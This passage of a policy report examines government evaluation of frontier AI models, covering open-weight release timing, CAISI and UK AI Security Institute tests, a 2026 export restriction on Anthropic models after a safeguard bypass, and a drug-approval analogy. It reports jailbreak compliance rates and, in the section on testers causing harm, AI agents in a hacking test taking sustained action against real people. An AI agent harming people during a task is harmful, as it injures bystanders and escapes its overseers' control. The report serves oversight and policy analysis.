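The institute's results appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale. OpenAI's safeguards still restricted the public's access to that ability. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, anyone could have downloaded them before the results appeared.

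### Testing Chinese models after their release

A government can test a model with published weights without anyone's consent. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has before abilities that companies now keep behind their own safeguards become available without those safeguards. The comparison doesn't show what either model could do after a skilled team retrained it.

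In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. In one test, which combined plainly malicious requests with a common method of getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The Commerce Department's evaluation of DeepSeek is useful to a business considering building a chatbot on the model. It is much less useful for judging what a capable attacker gains from the weights, because such an attacker can remove any open model's refusals. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but the department also had a national industry to promote, and readers should check whether the comparison answers their question.

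### Whether a government test has changed a release

Government tests have led to some changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment, which developers can often fix before launch. But there seems to be no public case of a company cancelling or postponing a release because a government test found the model too dangerous. This could have happened privately, since neither country routinely publishes its findings before a release.

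The nearest case came after release, when the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Commerce Department acted after Amazon warned it that people could get around Fable's safeguards. So the government acted on a company's warning rather than on anything CAISI had found.

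Anthropic trained a new filter and said it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). CAISI's tests may have helped get the models back online.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers agreed both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their verdict doesn't explain why the government needed to act. This account of the verdict is also Anthropic's own, so it has the same weakness as any developer's summary of an outside finding.

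The government never published its order, reasons or legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Just Security thinks Commerce most likely relied on its powers over exports. The episode shows that a government can stop access to a hosted model within a day without showing anyone the evidence. It is unclear whether Commerce could use the same power to stop an American company from publishing weights, because American export rules have generally exempted software that is freely available to the public.

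### What a government evaluator has that others lack

A state evaluator's income doesn't depend on selling tests to developers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for its institute in October 2026. No AI company had to approve the money. The institute can report an embarrassing finding without losing a client, though it could still lose access to the developer's next model.

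Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. An intelligence service may know which weapons programmes are stuck and on what problem, or what criminal hackers can already do. That knowledge would help evaluators set the baseline, over which developers have a lot of discretion, and decide which stages of an attack to test.

A company also has more to lose by refusing a request when it comes from a government, which may buy its products or regulate them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicts that the voluntary American process could become one that companies feel they have to follow. That would give the state more access, but companies might also agree to things the law doesn't require for fear of retaliation by officials.

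### Why a government's word isn't enough

A government tester that needs the developer's consent is in much the same position as METR or SecureBio for access to the next model. It has more bargaining power, but the developer still decides when to provide the model, which version to provide and how much information to share.

Staffing also limits government testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has recruited leading technical people despite paying less than the private sector. It can't count on continuing to do so, and its former staff will have skills that are valuable to the companies they tested. Taylor, for example, moved from CAISI to an AI company.

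Government testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its AI agents, during a hacking test with internet access, had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access and started watching tests as they ran. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. The pause was responsible, but a country with a single testing body has no obvious substitute when that body stops, and a developer under no legal duty to wait could release a model in the meantime.

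Governments have their own interests too. Trump's June 2026 order lists "our global AI dominance" among its aims, and a memorandum three days later told national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. The US government therefore tests, promotes and buys from the same companies. It may also clash with a particular company for other reasons. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

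These interests differ between agencies, since a security agency may gain influence by finding danger, while a ministry of industry may prefer to find none. As with a developer's studies, a finding that goes against the tester's interests deserves more weight. A CAISI report that an American model was more dangerous than a Chinese one would be harder to dismiss than the opposite finding. Britain has less at stake in the American companies, so its institute's findings about their models may be easier to believe, but the September episode showed how easily a foreign government can lose access.

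For the public, the biggest weakness of government testing is still that an institute may publish nothing about a model. It may have found no problem, found one and told only ministers, or never tested the model. A government could remove part of this doubt with little effort, and without helping attackers, by publishing a list of every model it tested before release, with the dates, the versions and whether it had the access it asked for.

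### How the state checks a drug

Drug companies also pay for and run most of the studies on which their approvals depend. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States usually run no trials themselves, but they see the data and can refuse approval.

In outline, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to:

1. submit its plans to the FDA before the first trial in people there;
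2. carry out the trials, often after discussing the design of the main ones with the FDA;
3. hand over the results, normally including data on individual patients and the trials that went badly;
4. answer questions while FDA staff reanalyse the data and inspect some of the places where the trials took place;
5. wait for approval before selling the drug.

Under this arrangement, the interested party still pays for the study and does much of the work, but it no longer controls which results count or how good they must be. Research on industry sponsorship suggests that readers of medical journals may still see a flattering selection of results, but the regulator doesn't have to rely on that selection. In the earlier example, seeing the two failed studies as well as the published pass raises the estimated chance of danger from 5.3% to 78%.

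Drug companies also pay fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing work, and critics worry that this makes the agency too friendly to them. But a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a rival American agency. Some reformers propose a similar levy on AI developers.

An AI version could work without a large state laboratory. The developer has the best methods and the most computing power, so it would retrain its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would then give the government the retrained model, the complete transcripts, a list of every version it had tested and the threshold it had registered. Government staff would rerun a random sample of the tests and spend their remaining time on attacks the developer hadn't tried.

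The comparison with drug approval has limits. A pill stays chemically the same from the trial to the pharmacy, while developers may change a model until days before launch. Drug regulators also have decades of experience with accepted methods. Patients as a group bear most of a drug's risk and get most of its benefit, which makes the two easier to weigh, but a model may harm people who never used it. The whole drug approval process takes years, and few people would accept that delay for every language model.

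But the case for checking before release is stronger for open weights than for drugs. If a regulator discovers a dangerous side effect after approving a drug, it can stop further sales and tell doctors to stop prescribing it, which protects most of the people still taking it. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in published weights has no similar way to stop people from getting or using them.

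### When another country's company publishes the weights

No national law can reliably delay an open-weight release by a company that operates entirely abroad. Anthropic said the technique that led to the ban on its models also worked on Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and The Record reports that Kimi faced no comparable restriction. The Commerce Department could order an American company to cut off foreign users, but it had no similar way to take a Chinese company's model away from people who already had it.

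A government can still limit ordinary use. It can forbid its own agencies to run the model, or stop companies under its jurisdiction from hosting it or building it into products. The EU can threaten to fine a foreign developer that wants to sell anything in Europe. These measures protect customers from a badly secured product, but a criminal with a copy on a private computer can ignore them.

Governments could also negotiate early access to each other's models. The White House's reluctance to let Britain test American models suggests how hard that would be between rivals, who might fear giving away secrets or confirming a weakness. An easier agreement might only require developers to announce a model's release date and general abilities in advance. Z.ai's 14-day delay with GLM-5.3 gave outsiders similar notice without a treaty.

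The most useful thing a government can do alone may be to test today's closed models to forecast what later open models will be able to do. GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale in mid-November 2026. If open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, weights with similar hacking ability could be public between about March and June 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards. The gap has been shrinking, so this could happen sooner. However, the institute measured the gap on other tests, and a laboratory abroad might decide not to publish its weights.

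Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse for an attack. This advice applies whichever company or country publishes the next model. There is no equally quick response to a model that helps people make biological weapons, because vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take years to build.
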